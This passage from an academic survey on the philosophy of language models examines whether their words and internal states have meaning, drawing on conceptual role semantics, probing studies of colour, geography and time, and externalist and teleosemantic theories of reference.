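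Defining meaning as role within the system makes it hard to explain errors. Block cites Saul Kripke's question of what distinguishes someone who wrongly says that 57 + 65 = 5 from someone who means by "+" a function that gives 5 for those two numbers. If a state's role includes every inference a model is disposed to make, none of those inferences can count as a mistake. Brandom can appeal to a community that treats some inferences as incorrect. Arai and Tsugawa suggest that training on human feedback connects models to such norms. That may be right, but the norms then come from outside the model, so relations among its internal states don't fix meaning on their own.

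### Perception, action and the second factor

The philosophers who developed these theories were thinking of people, who see and do things. In Block's version, a role connects sensory inputs to behavioural outputs. The role of "rain" might include seeing drops on the window, inferring that the path is wet and putting on boots. A model that only reads and writes text can make the inference, but it can't see the drops or put on boots. Brandom's own version, strong inferentialism, also includes perception. Arai and Tsugawa acknowledge that text-only models may fit only "hyper-inferentialism", which leaves perception out.

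Someone could therefore accept either theory about people and still deny that a text-only model has the same meanings we do. It doesn't follow that the model has none. Piantadosi and Hill think meaning can be more or less rich. The word "water" had a role before anyone knew what water was made of, and that discovery enriched the role. The objection is also weaker against models that process images and carry out actions on a computer.

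A role might also determine what a state is about without being its content. *Conceptual Role Semantics* defends the theory of that name, which is about what gives representations their meanings, but denies that the theory must identify a symbol's meaning with its role. Block uses Hilary Putnam's example of Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that a different substance, XYZ, takes the place of water. A person on Earth and their double on Twin Earth could have states with the same internal role, although one is thinking about water and the other about XYZ. In Block's two-factor theory, the internal role is one factor and the relation to the world is the other. Similarly, we all use the word "I" by the same rule, but it refers to whoever is speaking.

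This theory can account for English\*, the imagined language with the same statistics as English but different meanings. Models trained on the two languages could have the same internal roles and differ only in the second factor, their relation to the world. Jerry Fodor accused Block of a "fallacy of subtraction", because what is left of meaning after removing its relation to the world may not be meaning. Block replies that it doesn't matter what we call the internal factor, as long as a complete theory of meaning needs it. That is a good reply about people, who have both factors, but a sceptic about models can accept it and say that models have only the internal one.

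### The rule for "and"

Logical words should be the easiest case for role theorists, because "and" doesn't refer to an object. *Inferentialism, Australian-Style* describes the usual account, on which a mental symbol AND picks out conjunction if accepting P and accepting Q lead to accepting P AND Q, and accepting P AND Q leads to accepting each. A model that follows these rules would mean conjunction by "and".

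In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye grant this account of logical words and that models follow the rules, but still deny the conclusion. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. The 1 could stand for "true", but it could also stand for high voltage or a bright lamp. The pattern is the same in each case, so it can't by itself make the gate about the truth of two propositions. The rules yield conjunction only if whatever replaces P and Q already has propositional content. The same gate even computes "or" if we read 1 as "false" and 0 as "true".

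Piantadosi and Hill ask for more than this pattern, since they require AND to interact correctly with symbols for TRUE and FALSE. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can then ask what gives those symbols their meaning. The best reply extends Block's point about physics, that "force" doesn't need to have its meaning before "mass" does. Likewise, "and" and the sentences it joins may acquire their content together. In a language model, those sentences also take part in many other inferences, unlike the inputs to a gate.

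This reply requires something in the model that counts as accepting a sentence, because otherwise nothing would distinguish "and" from "or". A state that makes the model use the sentence as a premise in later answers is a better candidate than merely writing the sentence, since a model can complete a statement of a popular myth without relying on the myth elsewhere. The direction in activation space that separates true statements from false ones, whether or not they are negated, might be part of such a state, but we would need to show that the model's inferences depend on it.

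Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still propose a different interpretation of the whole network at once. But their objection would then be about whether any structure, however large, can settle what it represents, rather than about "and" in particular. They also rely on their argument from intentions for the claim that a model's outputs don't express propositions, so role theorists who reject that argument can reject this objection too.

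### Where syntax ends

Søgaard suspects that sceptics and role theorists largely agree about models and disagree about what counts as syntax. If syntax covers only which word forms follow which, a model needs more than syntax to infer that someone who bought a car bought a vehicle. On a broader definition, syntax includes every process that works on the form of symbols, so all of a computer's inferences are syntactic. Searle takes the broader view and concludes that programs have no semantics. In *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics*, Rapaport argues instead that syntax is enough for the semantics a computer needs to understand language, and that this "syntactic semantics" is a form of conceptual role semantics.

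Søgaard argues that sceptics can deny that models have inferential semantics only by claiming that models memorised all their inferences. That is implausible, because models are too small to memorise their training data and they generalise to new text. Søgaard therefore assumes that the sceptics really hold P2, the view that models have inferential but not referential semantics. An experiment may not settle where the boundary between the two lies, because a model that has learned to distinguish nouns from verbs can look much like one that has learned to distinguish things from processes.

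This is a fair reading of Bender and Koller, who grant that models capture similarities between words. It fits Titus less well, since Titus asks whether meanings help to explain what a model does, and a model could generalise even if they don't. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. If Søgaard is right, some of the other half may have agreed about what models do but had a stricter standard for understanding.

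## Meaning as structure shared with the world

Søgaard, Ellie Pavlick and Holger Lyre think that the relations among a model's states can give those states reference as well as meaning, if these relations match relations among things in the world. A model could then refer to cities and colours without having perceived any. Someone can accept that the relations provide meaning and still deny that any of the states refers to Warsaw.

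### What a structural correspondence is

Let V be a set of internal states with a relation R among them, and let E be a set of outside things with a relation S. A structural correspondence is a mapping f from V to E such that, for any two states a and b,

if R(a, b), then S(f(a), f(b))

If the converse also holds, and f pairs the states and the things one to one, the two structures are isomorphic.

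For activations, the relation is usually a comparison of distances. Imagine a model with only two numbers per vector, which has (1, 5) for Warsaw, (1, 3) for Berlin and (4, −1) for Paris:

| Pair | Distance between vectors | Distance between cities |
|---|---|---|
| Warsaw and Berlin | 2.0 | about 520 km |
| Berlin and Paris | 5.0 | about 880 km |
| Warsaw and Paris | 6.7 | about 1,370 km |

Both columns have the same order, so the mapping preserves the relation "closer together than". The arrangement of the vectors matches that of the cities, though no individual vector resembles a city. Søgaard calls this a second-order similarity.

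A correspondence can also be partial. Researchers often measure it with Kendall's τ, which takes every two distances and checks whether both columns put them in the same order:

τ = (agreements − disagreements) / comparisons

All three comparisons agree here, so τ = 1. If the vectors for Berlin and Paris were further apart than those for Warsaw and Paris, one comparison would disagree and τ would be 1/3. An unrelated arrangement gives a value around 0.

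### How structure could fix reference

The octopus in Bender and Koller's story has never encountered a coconut, so nothing seems to connect its states to coconuts. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, notes that the story is most persuasive if a state can be about something only through causal or informational links. Shared structure might be another way. If the octopus's states for "coconut", "palm", "rope" and thousands of other words formed a pattern that matched the things on the islands, the state for "coconut" would have a position in that pattern that corresponds only to coconuts.

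Søgaard supports this with work on matching sets of vectors. Programs can align the word vectors of two languages without any translated examples by finding a transformation that makes the two shapes coincide. The aligned vectors can then be used to produce a bilingual dictionary. Researchers have also matched word vectors with vectors from image-processing systems, using very few known pairs. Søgaard argues that none of this would work if language models had learned only syntax or inferential relations.

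Søgaard accepts that this evidence supports only weak reference, meaning reference to some representation of the world. The matching shows that a word's position in the structure carries enough information to find its counterpart in another representation, but the researchers do the matching, not the model. To support strong reference, researchers would need to show that the structure corresponds to the things themselves and that these correspondences affect what the model does.

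### Colour terms

Researchers have found internal representations that correspond to board positions in models trained on game moves, and to colours, places and dates in models trained on ordinary text. Colour is a good test because psychologists have measured its structure. In the CIELAB colour space, each colour is a point in three dimensions, and the distance between two points reflects how different the colours look to people.

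Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, used data from 51 people who had named 330 colour chips in American English. They represented each of the 18 most common terms by the average colour of the chips given that name. They collected vectors for the same terms from BERT and the similar models RoBERTa and ELECTRA, using sentences like "the skirt is red", and compared the similarities between the terms' colours with the similarities between their vectors.

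In these and other sentences, the best layers of BERT and ELECTRA reached a τ of 0.23 to 0.26. This match is weak but better than chance, and it disappeared after shuffling the colours' positions. RoBERTa reached 0.33 on colour terms presented without a sentence, though scores in that condition varied so much that the average across layers was close to zero.

Abdou and colleagues also trained linear maps from the vectors to colour space. These maps explained up to 78 percentage points more of the variation than was explained after shuffling.

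Simple word statistics did nearly as well. FastText, a program that gives each word one fixed vector, had a τ of 0.23, and counts of which words occur within three places of a colour term had a τ of 0.17. With linear maps, these baselines scored between 0.70 and 0.72. Abdou and colleagues write that large pretrained models capture the structure of colour markedly better, but word associations already provided most of the structure in their results.

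*Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that the correspondence also varies by layer, often peaking in the middle of a network and falling off in later layers, perhaps because those layers prepare the choice of the next token. We can't tell from this decline whether the model uses the correspondence, since it could still guide intermediate steps. The paper also reports that descriptions containing a basic colour term matched colour space better than figurative ones.

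### Places and dates

The best-known study of this kind is Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They gave Meta's Llama-2 models the names of 39,585 places, recorded the activations at the last token of each name, and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from them. They used the same method to predict the years in which 37,539 historical figures died, and repeated it on four other sets of names, titles and headlines.

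Each probe's score is its R², the share of the variation that its predictions account for. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. With the 70-billion-weight model, R² was 0.91 for places around the world and 0.84 for years of death, but only 0.36 for places within New York City. Nonlinear probes did hardly any better.

A probe could get such scores even if the model contained no map. Suppose the model has a separate direction for each country, with no geographical arrangement among them. A probe trained on labelled examples could learn to add 52 degrees of latitude for "is in Poland" and 40 for "is in Spain", in which case the geography would be in the probe rather than the model.

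To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when training the probes. For each place, they measured error as the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Random guessing would give an error of 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16. The probes tended to put a left-out country in the right direction from the others but in the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the models have spatial features of their own, since a hierarchy of regional features could produce the same result.

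*World Properties without World Models* repeated the analysis with fixed vectors that involve no processing of context. Some of these were averages of the word vectors in a name. Others came from Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article one vector based on the words around links to it and the articles it is linked with. On the places and people for which an article vector was available, the results were:

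| Source of the vectors | R² for latitude | Median error for places (km) | R² for year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors, averaged | 0.48 | 3,480 | 0.54 |
| Wikipedia2Vec article vectors | 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion weights | 0.77 | 1,192 | 0.74 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion weights | 0.89 | 758 | 0.82 |

The words that track longitude help to explain how fixed vectors can do so well, even though none of these words is a coordinate. Places further east have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and places further west have vectors closer to those of "ucla" and "purdue".

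A high R² is also weak evidence of a detailed map. Knowing only which country each place was in, and always guessing the middle of that country's places, would give an R² of 0.96. Within countries, Llama-2's predicted latitudes correlated with the true ones at only 0.36, compared with 0.25 for the article vectors. When the study left out a whole continent during training, every set of vectors predicted that continent's coordinates worse than a constant guess.

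The language models still have an advantage that R² only partly reflects. Pythia's typical error is half that of the article vectors, although their R² values are nearly the same. The article vectors also had a head start, because each one already corresponds to a particular Paris or London, while the transformers had to infer which place a name refers to. The extra accuracy could come from an internal map or from richer word associations that sort places into countries more reliably, and probing can't distinguish between these explanations.

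### How text takes on the shape of the world

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain mathematically why word statistics produce such shapes. Let P(i) be how often word i occurs and P(i, j) how often i and j occur near each other. For months, they find that roughly

P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) C(d)

where d is the time between the two months and C is a function that falls as d grows. January goes with February about as often as June goes with July, once we allow for how common each word is.

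Programs such as word2vec build their vectors from a table of these associations. In the table for the months, each row is the previous row shifted by one place. The patterns that best summarise a table like this are waves, and the slowest wave goes through one cycle a year. If t is the number of the month, the two most important coordinates of its vector are therefore proportional to

(cos 2πt/12, sin 2πt/12)

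The points for the months form a circle, with January opposite July. The same reasoning gives a curve for historical years, which don't repeat, and smooth map-like patterns for places. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of large language models.

They then removed every co-occurrence of two months from the Wikipedia statistics. The word vectors still formed a circle with the months in the right order, because many other words are seasonal. For example, "ski" occurs more with "December" than with "August", and "beach" occurs more with "August". The team tested this only in word vectors, so we don't know whether a language model trained on text altered this way would still arrange the months in a circle.

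The pattern in the text comes from a pattern in the world, as it does with neighbouring cities. But text can also reflect the geography of an imaginary place. Gurnee and Tegmark cite a 2012 study by Louwerse and Benesh in which the wording of *The Lord of the Rings* encoded the layout of Middle-earth.

### Newman's objection

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised a problem for Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. If we may choose any relation, any set of things has every structure that its size allows. For example, we can pair the three vectors for Warsaw, Berlin and Paris with a teaspoon, Napoleon and the number seven. If we define the "gap" between the teaspoon and Napoleon as 2, between Napoleon and seven as 5, and between the teaspoon and seven as 6.7, the vectors correspond perfectly to these three things. If correspondence were enough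 for reference, the model would refer to the teaspoon, Napoleon and seven as much as to the cities.

Søgaard replies that we can't choose the relations arbitrarily. Distance between vectors is fixed in advance as cosine distance, and the relations in the world have to be recognisable ones, such as distance in space or time, not invented ones. Søgaard adds that a model's structure matches the world only approximately, so objections to perfect isomorphisms may not apply.

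This reply works against arbitrary relations, but it fits some of the evidence better than the rest. Abdou and colleagues fixed their similarity measures before calculating τ, and the match was weak. The map in Llama-2 is much more accurate, but the probe learned from labelled examples which directions to read and how to stretch them. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) suggests why a distance measured across the whole activation space might work poorly. Besides the meaning of "boat", a model's vector for the word carries information about its first letter, its grammar and its resemblance to "coat", so the researchers looked for relations of meaning in a smaller part of the space. If the correspondence appears only after we select that part, the distance measure isn't entirely fixed in advance.

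Natural relations can also match more than one thing. The twelve months form a circle, and so do the twelve hours on a clock face. Mapping January to one o'clock, February to two o'clock and so on preserves every distance, using only relations that people already recognise. A larger structure would help separate the two, since "ski" is closer to the winter months than to the early hours. But it would have to exclude every rival mapping of this kind, and the approximate matches that researchers have found leave room for many.

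### Two conditions for using a correspondence

Williams agrees that correspondences are too easy to find. Following the philosopher Nicholas Shea, Williams holds that a correspondence can give a system's states their content only if the system exploits it, meaning that the system's success at some task depends on it.

The standard example is the place cells in a rat's hippocampus, which fire when the rat is in particular locations. Cells for neighbouring locations tend to excite one another, so the connections between the cells correspond to the layout of the rat's surroundings. According to several models of route planning, the rat's brain can find the shortest way to a goal by running through these connections while the rat is standing still. If the connections didn't match the layout, the rat would take worse routes.

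Williams divides exploitation into two conditions. One, *causal sensitivity*, requires later processing to depend on the internal relation. Shea gives the colour of neurons as an example of a relation that fails this condition: slight differences in shade between the neurons in someone's brain might happen to match some pattern in the world, but nothing in the brain responds to those differences. Because the condition concerns relations *between* states, the usual interventions aren't enough to establish it. When Meng and colleagues restored activations to see which ones brought back "Paris", they tested whether particular states mattered, but not whether the distance or direction from one state to another did.

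*Success relevance* requires the system to do better at its task because the internal relation matches this particular outside structure. Distances between states in a frog's brain might by chance match distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the frog's brain is sensitive to the distances between its own states, their match with the asteroids doesn't explain why the frog catches flies.

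### Adding the vector for "capital of"

Williams's main evidence for causal sensitivity is another experiment by Merullo and colleagues on the additive updates by which models recall capitals. They gave GPT2-Medium a question about the capital of France with its answer, followed by the same question about Poland. At layer 19, the feed-forward network added a vector that changed the model's leading candidate from "Poland" to "Warsaw". The researchers saved that vector and gave the model a nonsense prompt that repeated "table mug free China", so that it was about to produce "China" again. When they replaced the feed-forward outputs in layers 18 to 23 with the saved vector, the leading candidate became "Beijing".

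Across 248 countries and territories, the same vector raised the correct capital from about tenth place to about third on average. The correct capital came first in 21.3% of cases. In about 37%, the vector had no real effect, and the country's name usually stayed in first place. The failure rate was 20% for US state capitals and 4% for a vector that capitalised words. Merullo and colleagues suspect that the model had only weak associations for countries that people seldom write about. The method had a smaller effect on capitals in GPT-J, a larger model.

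These results are good evidence that one direction in activation space has a similar effect for many countries. Williams speculates that the model might compute the offset from "France" to "Paris" and apply the same offset to "Poland", which would make it sensitive to a relation between two vectors. The experiment shows that adding a fixed vector works, but it doesn't show that the model gets the vector by comparing France with Paris. Even if it does, the relation between the vectors could correspond to the relation between countries and their capitals or to the relation between the words for them.

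### If Poland moved its capital

Whether a model's states represent countries or words is a question of success relevance, and Williams sees a serious rival explanation. A model's states for colour terms may match the colours only because they match how people use the terms, and that usage matches the colours. If the model's success depends on the match with usage, the match with the colours is a side effect. The near-equal scores of fastText and BERT fit this explanation well, as does the theory of the circle of months.

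What counts as success depends on the task the model performs. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, and for a while hardly anyone hears about it. People keep writing that the capital is Warsaw, and a model trained before the change keeps answering "Warsaw". That answer is now a failure if the model's task is to name the capital, but still a success if its task is to predict what people write. Nothing inside the model has changed, and its states correspond to the same things as before, except for Poland's current capital.

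According to Williams, how a model was trained determines which of the two descriptions fits it. A model that has only been pretrained has the task of predicting text, whereas training on human feedback can give it the task of answering truthfully.

This doesn't immediately settle what the states are about, because a system can use one thing to keep track of another. A model that only predicts text might use facts about the world to do it. To imitate someone who is bad at geography, it could start from the actual capitals and then adjust its answer away from the truth. It could also rely only on associations between words. Either mechanism could perform the task, so Williams thinks we need experiments to find out which one the model uses.

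Søgaard thinks the evidence is already sufficient. Models draw inferences from relations between their vectors, and several studies have found that models perform better when their structure is closer to that of knowledge bases or of models of other languages. But a better model would probably match both the facts and the wording of text more closely, so this pattern doesn't show which match explains the better performance. The disagreement matters on Shea's theory, which requires a correspondence to explain success without mediation. If a model tracks the world only by tracking text, the correspondence with text may be the unmediated one. Søgaard also reports an objection by the philosopher Frances Egan, who doubts that the system itself determines which correspondence is unmediated, because this seems to depend on which explanation we find simpler.

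### Moving cities inside a model

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, came closest to testing success relevance for geography. They trained probes to read coordinates from the activations of GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion weights, and then used the probes to change those activations. If h is the vector over a city's name and L is the distance between the probe's reading and the city's true position, one step of the change is

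h′ = h − ∂L/∂h

Repeating this makes the probe's reading more accurate. Adding the gradient instead of subtracting it makes the reading worse.

One test used a separate classifier trained to name a city's country from the model's last layer. Improving the coordinates in an earlier layer raised the classifier's accuracy and worsening them lowered it, while random changes made no difference. Moving Tokyo's coordinates towards Buenos Aires raised the scores for Argentina and Brazil and lowered those for Japan, China and South Korea, though not by enough to change the answer.

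In the more important test, Chen and colleagues changed the model's vector for a city's name at layer 12 and had the model complete a sentence saying which country the city "is located in". Moving the vector 80 steps towards the city's true coordinates raised the model's accuracy by 0.18 percentage points, while moving it 80 steps in the opposite direction reduced accuracy to nearly zero. The researchers suggest that better coordinates helped so little because the model was already about as accurate as it could be.

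The large drop is hard to interpret because the paper reports no comparison with random changes for this test. Pushing a vector far enough in almost any direction may take it out of the range that later layers can handle. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, a post by Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, demonstrates this problem in a small network that predicts images of a car on a hill. The network's vectors for the car's position lay on a curve. Moving a vector along the curve moved the car smoothly, but moving it in a straight line between two positions garbled the image partway. The small improvement in Chen and colleagues' experiment is more informative than the drop, since random changes would be unlikely to make answers more accurate. The improvement was statistically reliable but too small to show that the model relies much on coordinates.

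Williams adds two criticisms. GPT-Neo had been trained only to predict text, so by Williams's standard the researchers should have measured whether its answers became more probable continuations rather than whether they became true. They also changed only the match with real geography, so we don't know whether improving the match with word statistics would have helped as much or more.

### Separating the world from the text

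Williams proposes an experiment to make that comparison. It needs a subject on which the world and word associations differ. Canberra is the capital of Australia, but the word "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney". Similarly, "Nigeria" may occur more often with "Lagos" than with the name of its capital, Abuja. Researchers would choose a layer and alter its activations in two ways. One change would bring the relations among the vectors closer to the actual relations between countries and capitals. The other would bring them closer to the pattern of which words occur together. If the model exploits the correspondence with the world, the first change should improve its performance more than the second in at least one layer. Weakening the correspondence with the world should then harm performance more than weakening the correspondence with word co-occurrence.

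For a model that has only been pretrained, performance would be measured by the probability it assigns to text that people actually write, over a wide range of prompts. For a model trained on human feedback, it would be measured by the truth of the model's answers. The two measures could give different results for the same layer.

Nobody appears to have published this experiment. *World Properties without World Models* compares word statistics with a model's activations, but only by what a probe can decode, and does not test causal effects. Chen and colleagues changed activations but tested only one of the two correspondences. A combined study looks feasible with existing methods, though it would have to keep the two changes equal in size and the altered vectors within the range the model normally produces.

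The sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra" is part of the text, so even a clear result would show only whether a model relies on something better than simple associations between pairs of words. To separate the world from what people write about it, we would need cases where most writers are wrong but the text contains enough information to work out the truth. The Kraków case isn't one, because a model trained before the move has no information from which to infer it.

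## Meaning inherited from speakers or fixed by training

Suppose one model learns from English and another from English\*, the imagined language with the same statistics but different meanings, and both end up with the same weights. If "coconut" refers to coconuts when the first model writes it but not when the second does, the difference must lie in how the models came about. Some philosophers look for it in the history of the words a model learned, and others in what training selected the model's internal states to do.

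### How names travel

Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, adapts one of Kripke's examples to show that a speaker can use a name to refer to someone even if everything she has heard about that person is false. Martha has lived in isolation for years and has never heard of Barack Obama. The first person she meets is a conspiracy theorist, who tells her only that Obama was not born in the United States, which is false. If Martha repeats this, or asks whether Obama is still alive, she is talking about Obama. The example counts against an older view, which Kripke attributed to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, that a speaker associates a name with a body of information and the name refers to whoever fits that information.

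In Kripke's own account, someone first names a person or thing, either by pointing to it or by describing it. Other people then pick up the name and pass it on, and the name keeps its reference because the chain of speakers leads back to the person or thing first named. People who learn the name must also intend to use it for whatever the person they heard it from was referring to. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to a pet aardvark doesn't meet this condition.

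Hilary Putnam made a similar point about words for kinds of things. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points to an elm and says "This is a beech", the statement is false, so "beech" must refer to beeches even when that speaker uses it. Putnam thought this was partly because ordinary speakers defer to experts. Kripke and Putnam are externalists, who hold that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head.

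### From ants to language models

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) apply externalism to language models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*. They imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, a student who has read this sentence in a very short article, texts it to a friend. Kurt Gödel actually proved it, so Luke has said something false about Giuseppe Peano, whereas the ants have said nothing. They differ because Luke's word has a history that leads back to Peano. Luke's knowledge can't explain the difference, because his one substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead.

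Suppose that a model trains on the same article and produces the same sentence. Sceptics say that the model has access only to the forms of words, and that form doesn't determine reference. Mandelkern and Linzen accept the second claim but deny that it settles whether the model's words refer. They argue that the model learned from forms people had already used to refer to things, and that this history can fix what the words refer to even if the model can't find out about it. They can therefore say that the models trained on English and English\* write about different things.

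Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether a model's words refer depends mainly on whether it belongs to a community of speakers in the right way. They take its ability to hold ordinary conversations as some evidence that it does, but they don't claim to have proved that its words refer. They also imagine Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only through a screen that responds to his brainwaves. If Izzy learned to write "Get me out of here!" and to discuss Peano, most of us would accept that his words referred to things he had never perceived. The example is a good reply to anyone who thinks that reference requires perception, but it is less helpful for deciding whether a model belongs to a community of speakers, since we may count Izzy as a speaker partly because he is a person who wants to get out.

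### Whether passing on a name takes an intention

Kripke's condition that a speaker must intend to use a name as others do is a problem for this view, because it is unclear whether models can have such intentions. Gary Ostertag, for instance, has argued that externalism does not extend easily to models.

Mandelkern and Linzen distinguish a "thick" intention to refer to whatever fits the speaker's substantial beliefs from a "thin" intention to refer to whatever the word's history in the community determines. Reference can't require the thick kind, since Luke's "Peano" would then refer to Gödel. Young children presumably have thin intentions only implicitly, and Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models can have them too.

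Koch assumes that models have no mental states and argues that the names they use can still refer. Kripke's condition might require an intention to use the name as others do, or it might only rule out an intention to use it differently. The aardvark's owner fails both versions. A model without intentions passes the second, but so do the ants, so passing it can't be enough. According to Millière and Buckner, Koch's answer is that training plays the role for models that intentions play for people. Developers build models to reproduce patterns in human text, and this keeps the models' use of a name continuous with earlier uses.

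Jessica Pepp drops the requirement. Millière and Buckner report that she points to involuntary reference and children's use of words, and argues that mechanical repetition can be enough to borrow a word's reference. Borg similarly thinks that a model's words can get their standard meanings through deference to the linguistic community, even though the model lacks the "original intentionality" that agency would need.

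*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that a model's use of a name continues a human chain of communication, and instead derives the reference of the model's words from the intentions behind its design. Green (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, calls Koch's strategy needlessly controversial and proposes an alternative inspired by J. L. Austin. Koch has defended the Kripkean account in a reply. Baggio and Murphy, who grant models only inferential semantics, have written an internalist response to Mandelkern and Linzen. Søgaard reads them as rejecting externalism as a general explanation of reference but accepting it for some parts of speech.

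Koch's training mechanism seems a reasonable substitute for an intention to conform, because it makes a model's use of a name depend on how people have used it. But the mechanism also has to keep different chains apart. "Paris" can be a city in France or a city in Texas, and both uses may reach a model as the same token. When a person says "Paris", what they have in mind can settle which city they mean. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that we can often identify a word's sense without appealing to intentions. For example, the words around "kiwi" usually show whether a text is about the fruit or the bird, and researchers found in 2019 that BERT's vectors for an ambiguous word form separate clusters for its different senses. If a model's vectors help determine which chain it continues, the reference of its words depends partly on its internal states.

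### Names that a model makes up

A chain of earlier uses can't explain the reference of a name that nobody has used before. Lederman and Mahowald call this the *novel reference problem*. They defend "bibliotechnism", the view that models are a cultural technology, like libraries, and that their text gets its meaning from the human text behind it. But models can also introduce names. If a model draws a castle with keyboard characters, labels one of the towers "Orvane" and later says that Orvane needs a taller roof, the name seems to refer to that tower, even though the model couldn't have inherited the reference from earlier users.

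Millière and Buckner report that Lederman and Mahowald respond by adopting interpretationism, which holds that a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them to it gives the most tractable explanation of its behaviour. On this view, if the easiest way to explain the model's use of "Orvane" is that it intends to refer to the tower, it has that intention. Pepp suggests that having a particular object in mind is a more basic ability that comes before language, and that a model might have it through processing its input and its own text.

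Koch thinks models could also introduce names by description, as in "Let 'Orvane' be the tower on the left". This would work if the words in the description already referred to something. But when a model starts using a name without such a description, we need to know what ties the name to one tower rather than another. Interpretationists look for the answer in the model's behaviour, whereas on Pepp's suggestion it depends on the model's internal states.

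Millière and Buckner describe a 2023 study by Feng and Steinhardt, which found that models doing certain tasks link an entity to its attributes by adding "binding ID" vectors to their activations. A similar mechanism might link "Orvane" to the left tower. Researchers could test this by swapping the binding vectors of two towers and checking whether the model's later statements about "Orvane" fit the other tower. A successful swap would show how the model keeps track of the name, though a sceptic could still say that the model only links one piece of text to another.

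### Words that refer and states that might not

Causal-chain theories are about words, so they don't directly show whether a model's internal states have content. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), Cappelen and Dever stress that on Kripke's view, reference doesn't depend on how a symbol fits into a network's calculations. Mandelkern and Linzen likewise ask whether a model's *words* refer and set aside whether the model itself refers to anything. A model's word "Warsaw", like the one on a road sign, could refer to the city even if none of the model's activation patterns did.

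Søgaard argues that external chains are too permissive as an account of understanding. Suppose two models train on the same data, which contain a single sentence about slamming doors, and both correctly complete "Benny slams the" with "door". One model relies on the link between "slam" and "door", the other on an accidental link between "Benny" and "door". Both have the same connection to the people who wrote the text, and so would a model that had learned only that full stops often come before capital letters.

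This is a weak objection to Mandelkern and Linzen, who think that reference requires very little and that a speaker can refer to something while being badly wrong about it, but a stronger one to anyone who wants to derive internal content from the chain alone. Both models have the same chain, but only one has a state that connects slamming with doors. To say what such a state is about, we also need to know what it does in the model.

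### Selected functions

Many philosophers define a state's function by its history. The heart's function is to pump blood because past hearts helped animals survive and reproduce by pumping blood, which explains why animals still have hearts. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but that doesn't explain why animals still have them, so it isn't their function.

*Teleosemantics* is the family of theories that use functions like these to explain content. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed versions based on natural selection, and Nicholas Shea and others also include learning. On these theories, a neuron in the visual cortex that responds to an illusory edge is wrong because evolution favoured such neurons for carrying information about real edges. Likewise, a frog's state can be wrong about a bee if evolution selected that state because it helped frogs catch flies.

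Goldstein and Levinstein extend this idea to language models. They propose that the function of a configuration of weights depends on its role in reducing the training loss. The activations these weights produce could then represent whatever helped to reduce the loss. Training repeatedly adjusts one set of weights, unlike natural selection among many competing animals. But learning also changes individual people and animals, and teleosemantic theories often treat it as a kind of selection.

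It is harder to say what training selects a model's states to track. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the most detailed argument that some of these states track the world. They argue that text connects models to things in the world, and that training can give a model's states the function of carrying information about those things.

### A connection through other people's words

Models that learn only from text have no direct causal contact with what the text is about. But the people who wrote it did, and that contact affected what they wrote. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that even the order of words can reflect the order of events, as in "Veni, vidi, vici". They also argue that people depend on indirect connections all the time. Few of us have handled enriched uranium, yet we can think about it because others have told us about it. A model is likewise connected to the world through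 what people have written.

Williams doubts that this link carries enough information. We often talk about things that are absent, fictional or merely possible, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that there is a coconut nearby. This is a problem if a model's state is supposed to mean that a coconut is *present*, but it matters less for general information. Because coconuts float, many people write that they do, and a state that depends on those texts can carry information about coconuts even if the writers had none nearby.

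But a state needs more than information to have content, and prediction seems to be the wrong kind of task to supply the rest. According to Millière and Buckner, Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that next-token prediction doesn't seem able to give states the function of tracking the world. Predicting text well also means reproducing the writers' mistakes.

Coelho Mollo and Millière reply by distinguishing two kinds of function. A model's *proximate* function is to predict the next token, and its success at this depends only on text. Its *ultimate* function is whatever broader task it performs by predicting tokens, such as describing things accurately or solving a problem. They argue that training can give a model ultimate functions whose success depends on the world, and give separate arguments for post-training and pretraining.

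### The argument from post-training

Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine raters who compare pairs of answers and choose the more accurate one. Direct preference optimisation then adjusts the model's weights to make the chosen answers more probable and the rejected ones less probable. Suppose one of the model's states leads it to call Canberra the capital of Australia, while another leads it to say "Sydney". The raters prefer "Canberra", so training strengthens the first state's influence. That state now has its influence partly because Canberra is the capital. If the state later leads the model to name the wrong city, it fails at something training selected it to do.

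This argument doesn't require a model to be reliable, because states can have the function of tracking facts and still sometimes fail, as edge detectors do. Coelho Mollo and Millière also think that training a model to be helpful and harmless can give its states such functions, because whether an answer helps or harms someone depends on more than its wording.

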